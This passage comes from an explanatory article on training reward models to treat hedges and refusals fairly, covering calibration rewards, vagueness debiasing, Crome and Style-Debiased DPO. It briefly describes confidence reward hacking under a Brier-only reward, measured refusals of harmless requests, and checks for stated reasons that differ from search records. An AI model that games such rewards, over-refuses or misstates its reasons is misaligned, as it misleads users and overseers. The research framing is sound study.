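| Chosen response beats rejected response, no ratings | 83% | 82% |

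After training, the reward model's preferred rating depended on the response, and the model ranked responses without ratings almost as well as before. It still favoured the wrong rating more than a third of the time on both chosen and rejected responses.

Leng and colleagues then trained policies from two small language models and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The fairest comparison is with policies trained on the same prompts using the uncorrected reward model. Calibration error was lower in all 24 comparisons, but AUROC, which measures how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, was higher in only 16. On school maths with reasoning, the Llama policy's calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.19 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Without reasoning, its calibration error fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, because its confidence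 ratings were still close to the maximum while only about 12% of its answers were right.

An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by lowering every rating equally, but that wouldn't improve AUROC. The uneven AUROC results therefore suggest that part of the calibration gain came from lowering ratings overall. Another version trained the policy directly and kept the ordinary comparison between chosen and rejected responses in the loss. It raised AUROC in 9 of 12 cases relative to ordinary training on the same data. Because it also used a different training method, the improvement may not come from keeping that comparison.

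To adapt the method to hedges, a developer would replace the ratings with plain and hedged wording and use checked answers instead of preference labels. The weight on wrong answers should reflect the point at which a warning does more good than harm, and the data should include comparisons between right and wrong answers. Even then, the method helps only on subjects where the reward model can identify doubtful answers.

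### Penalizing vagueness instead of hedging

Some developers worry that a policy which can hedge freely will hide behind cautious language. They can discourage this without penalizing hedges if they target vagueness. A vague answer makes broad claims with little detail, while a hedged answer signals less than full confidence in a claim. The two often go together, but they don't have to:

| | Plain | Hedged |
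|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Exercise lowers the risk of diabetes." | "Exercise probably lowers the risk of diabetes." |
| Vague | "Exercise supports health." | "Exercise may support health in various ways." |

The paper by Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrates vagueness with an answer that contains no hedge. The specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". Every claim in the vague answer sounds certain, yet it is hard to imagine a study that would refute one. A good trial could count heavily against a hedged claim such as "Exercise probably lowers the risk of diabetes."

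To train against vagueness, the team had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses as overviews that sounded comprehensive but gave little detail. They combined 500 pairs made this way with 500 for length and 500 for jargon. The reward models preferred the vague version of an answer about 61% of the time before this training and 38.5% of the time afterwards. Their disagreement with human judges about vagueness fell by 17.9 percentage points, while their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

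The human judges were three of the authors, and most of the questions were about language processing research, where a broad overview is clearly worse than a detailed answer. People who ask a chatbot a casual question may be happy with an overview.

The team didn't measure what happened to hedges, and their rewriting prompt doesn't mention them. A rewriter that makes claims more general could easily add "can" or "often". The prompt for finding vague responses in the training data also doesn't define vagueness, so GPT-4o could have counted a carefully hedged answer as vague. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the hedges the same in both versions. Adding pairs in which a specific hedged answer beats a vague confident one would also help.

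Stock remarks such as "This is a complex issue" can be treated the same way. If deleting the remark wouldn't change what a reader would bet or do next, the label can favour the shorter version. If the answer goes on to explain what makes the issue complex, the remark may be useful, and the pair needs closer review.

### Changing quality instead of style

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, then has it rewrite answers to make one of those attributes better or worse. The better version is labeled as the preferred answer in the pair. The method avoids editing style directly.

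A developer could add "states its confidence accurately" and "admits what it leaves out" to the list of attributes. For the sleeping-pill question, one pair could match a partial answer that includes "I've left out the maximum" against a copy without that sentence, with the copy as the loser. Such pairs train the reward model to score the wording higher, which a tie can't do. But if the language model leaves calibration off the list, no pair will train the reward model to favor it.

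Crome also creates ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labeling them equally good. For example, "The combination is safe" and "The combination is probably safe" could both answer a question about medicines, but they are equally useless as answers to "How do I prune a rose?" The tie is correct whether or not the hedge was helpful in answering the original question.

This looks like a promising way to remove a flat penalty on hedges. If a reward model subtracts 3 points for "probably" on every question, it will also subtract them on the rose question, where the tie will push the penalty towards zero. Pairs that keep the original question can still teach the model when "probably" is useful. This prediction is based on how the ties work, and it assumes that the network can separate a hedge's effect on relevant answers from its effect on irrelevant ones.

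The method fails for responses that suit any question, such as "I can't help with that." If the new question is about roses, this refusal might be better than an off-topic answer about medicines, because it doesn't confuse the user. If the new question asks for something harmful, a refusal is correct. "I don't know" causes the same problem, so developers should keep both responses out of these ties.

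Every tested version of Crome that included ties beat the version without them. Ties between answers placed under an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. The team also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, which are close to ordinary style-swapped pairs, but warns that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

They also measured caution by having each reward model choose the best of up to 32 responses. When choosing from 32, Crome picked responses that complied with 39.4% of harmful requests and refused 6.0% of harmless ones, compared with 42.1% and 5.8% for an ordinary reward model. Crome's picks refused harmless requests slightly more often at all five sample sizes tested. The increase is small, but a developer who measured only harmful requests would have missed it.

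### Finding style-only pairs automatically

Style-Debiased DPO reverses the labels on pairs that differ only in style, and it finds those pairs in existing data. Yamamoto and Kawahara use a reference answer as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. A judge model scores their factual agreement from 0 to 1. The method counts the loser as wrong if the score is below 0.5 and treats all other pairs as differing only in style. About two thirds of the losing responses agreed with the reference answers. Ordinary training on all the pairs made those correct responses less likely too, and it didn't improve accuracy, while Style-Debiased DPO did.

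A score for factual agreement would probably treat most hedges as style. "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" name the same city, so the judge should give the pair a high score. The method would then label the hedged version as preferred, at a reduced weight.

That doesn't cancel all the pressure against hedging, because hedges are more common in wrong answers. For example, suppose the reference answer never hedges in 100 pairs, and 40 of the model's responses are wrong and 60 are right. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, about 10 of the wrong responses and 7 of the right ones would have a hedge. Ordinary training pushes against the hedge in all 17 pairs. The corrected training still pushes against it in 10 and pushes for it in 7, which count as about 4.5 because each has a weight of two thirds. Roughly a third of the original pressure remains, and it comes from wrong answers,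 where readers most need the warning.

For questions that are hard to judge without the source document, Yamamoto and Kawahara use a different score. The judge reads the document as well, and the method multiplies its verdict by

min(1, v_l / v_w),

where v_l and v_w are the shares of words in the losing and winning responses that belong to runs of three or more words copied from the document. The factor is meant to discount generic answers, but it can also react to a hedge. Suppose the document and the winning response both contain "The bridge is safe." All four words match, so v_w is 1. In "The bridge is probably safe," only "The bridge is" forms a long enough run, so v_l is 3/5 and the score can't exceed 0.6. In "The bridge, I think, is safe," no run is long enough. The score is 0, and the method classes the response as factually wrong.

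The effect would be smaller in a long answer, but whether a hedge counts as style shouldn't depend on where it falls in the sentence. A better version would ask the judge separately whether the facts agree and whether the confidence agrees. If only the confidence differs, the developer can label the pair by correctness or leave it out.

### Rewarding confidence separately

Another option is to keep confidence out of the reward model and train it with a reward of its own. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asks the policy for an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

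C − (c − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. Multiplying this out gives the same confidence reward that Guo and colleagues tested, so the policy again does best by stating its true confidence. The average reward is then p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the policy also gains by giving the answer it thinks most likely.

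The C at the front is essential because the Brier penalty alone could favor a deliberately wrong answer over one that is probably right. An answer that is 80% likely to be right would earn −0.16 on average, even at the best confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Tan and colleagues warn about this confidence reward hacking.

RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Guo and colleagues' reward applies a similar idea to uncertainty markers, which are closer to hedges. All these rewards need known answers, so they suit trivia and maths better than advice about a difficult conversation.

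Leng and colleagues tested a variant that needs no answer key. It removes the confidence rating from a response, has the reward model score the rest, and compares that score r with a running average m of recent scores. The final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5).

At full confidence this is 2r − m, and at zero confidence it is m, whatever the response's quality. Because the formula is linear in c, the best value of c is nearly always 0 or 1, even when the policy is 80% sure. For the Llama policy on commonsense questions without reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.05 compared with the same-prompt control. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.52 to 0.49, so the ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

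None of these confidence rewards directly teaches a model to choose between "probably" and "possibly". A developer could use the lexicon to convert each hedge into a number and then apply the RLCR formula. Suppose readers take "likely" to mean 65% and the policy's confidence is 80%. The average reward is then 0.62 for "likely", 0.64 for a phrase that readers take as 80%, and 0.60 for a plain answer that readers take as certain. These differences are so small that a slight length penalty could outweigh them, so the confidence reward would need a large weight.

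Yeh and colleagues add hedges after training by estimating how likely each finished answer is to be right, then rewriting it with wording that matches that likelihood. Their most reliable estimate came from sampling 20 answers per question and measuring how many agreed. It reduced calibration error in the wording by 45 to 59% when the system was tuned and tested on the same kind of question, and by 30 to 62% when the kinds differed. Language models, not people, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The system needs known answers for tuning, though far fewer than reinforcement learning does, and it doesn't address refusals.

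### When the rewriter changes too much

Most of these options rely on a language model to edit text, and it can make unwanted changes beyond correcting typos. When instructed to remove a hedge, it might replace "I think" with "definitely", or delete "in rare cases" along with "probably".

RATE deals with some of these errors by rewriting twice. For example, a rewriter told to add a hedge to "The bridge is safe, its been checked" might produce "The bridge is probably safe; it's been checked." Removing the hedge from that rewrite then gives "The bridge is safe; it's been checked." RATE compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. If the hedge lowers the score by 1 point and the corrected punctuation raises it by 0.5, the original and the first rewrite differ by only 0.5. The two rewrites differ by 1, because both have the correction.

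Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to measure bias but not to build their training pairs. In each training pair, the preferred response was left unchanged and the rejected one was rewritten once by GPT-4o. A reward model could learn from such pairs to penalize GPT-4o's writing habits as well as vagueness. Rewriting both responses would reduce that risk.

Double rewriting works only if both rewrites make the same errors. If the second one removes "in rare cases" as well as "probably", the two versions differ in a fact about the drug. It is also safer to add text and then remove it than to do the reverse. If one rewriter deletes "I'm not sure, because the two studies disagree", a second rewriter told to restore some doubt won't have the information about the studies and may invent a reason.

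RATE estimates an average effect, so occasional errors in either direction may do little harm, but a training label has to be right for its own pair. For hedges, a checker should compare the claims, numbers, conditions and sources in the two versions. For refusals, it should compare the five things that rewording can change and accept a tie only if the versions differ only in tone. A second language model can do most of the checking, but people should review a sample because the model may miss the same errors as the rewriter.

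### Labels and tests for ten swaps

The table applies these options to five hedge swaps and five refusal swaps. A conditional label depends on a fact outside the two responses, and the pair should be left out if nobody can establish that fact. The labels are recommendations based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them together. Because benchmark scores can miss a shift in the policy, the tests compare a policy trained with the pairs to one trained without them, except where the table mentions reward model scores.

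| Swap | Label | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably safe" / "likely safe" | Tie, if readers' ratings match in mean and spread | Does the reward model still score "safe" and "probably safe" differently when it should? |
| "Safe" / "probably safe" | Conditional: plain wins if the answer is right, hedged if it is wrong | Are hedged answers wrong more often than unhedged ones, and by a wider margin than before? |
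| "Probably safe" / "possibly safe" | Exclude, and use a separate confidence reward | How often are answers with each word right, on several subjects? |
| "Safe for most people" / "safe" | Conditional: the factually correct version wins | Does the policy keep warnings about rare side effects? |
| With / without "This is a complex issue" | Conditional: the shorter version wins if the remark adds nothing | Do specific hedged answers still score above vague confident ones? |
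| "Sorry, I won't give a maximum dose" / the same without "Sorry" | Tie | Have refusal rates changed on harmful prompts, or on harmless prompts that sound harmful? |
| "I can't give a maximum dose" / "I won't give a maximum dose" | Conditional: the true reason wins; tie if both are true and the user would do the same next | On questions where the developer knows whether the model has the answer, does the wording match? |
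| With / without "I've left out the maximum" | Conditional: the notice wins if the model withheld something, and loses if it didn't | How many deliberately partial answers to open questions admit the omission? |
| "A pharmacist can tell you" / "Let me know if there's anything else" | Conditional: the pharmacist wins if the advice is accurate and fits the request | Do the people and services that the policy recommends exist, and can they help? |
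| "My sources conflict" / "I couldn't find enough information" | Exclude, unless search records show which is true | Do the policy's stated reasons match its search records? |
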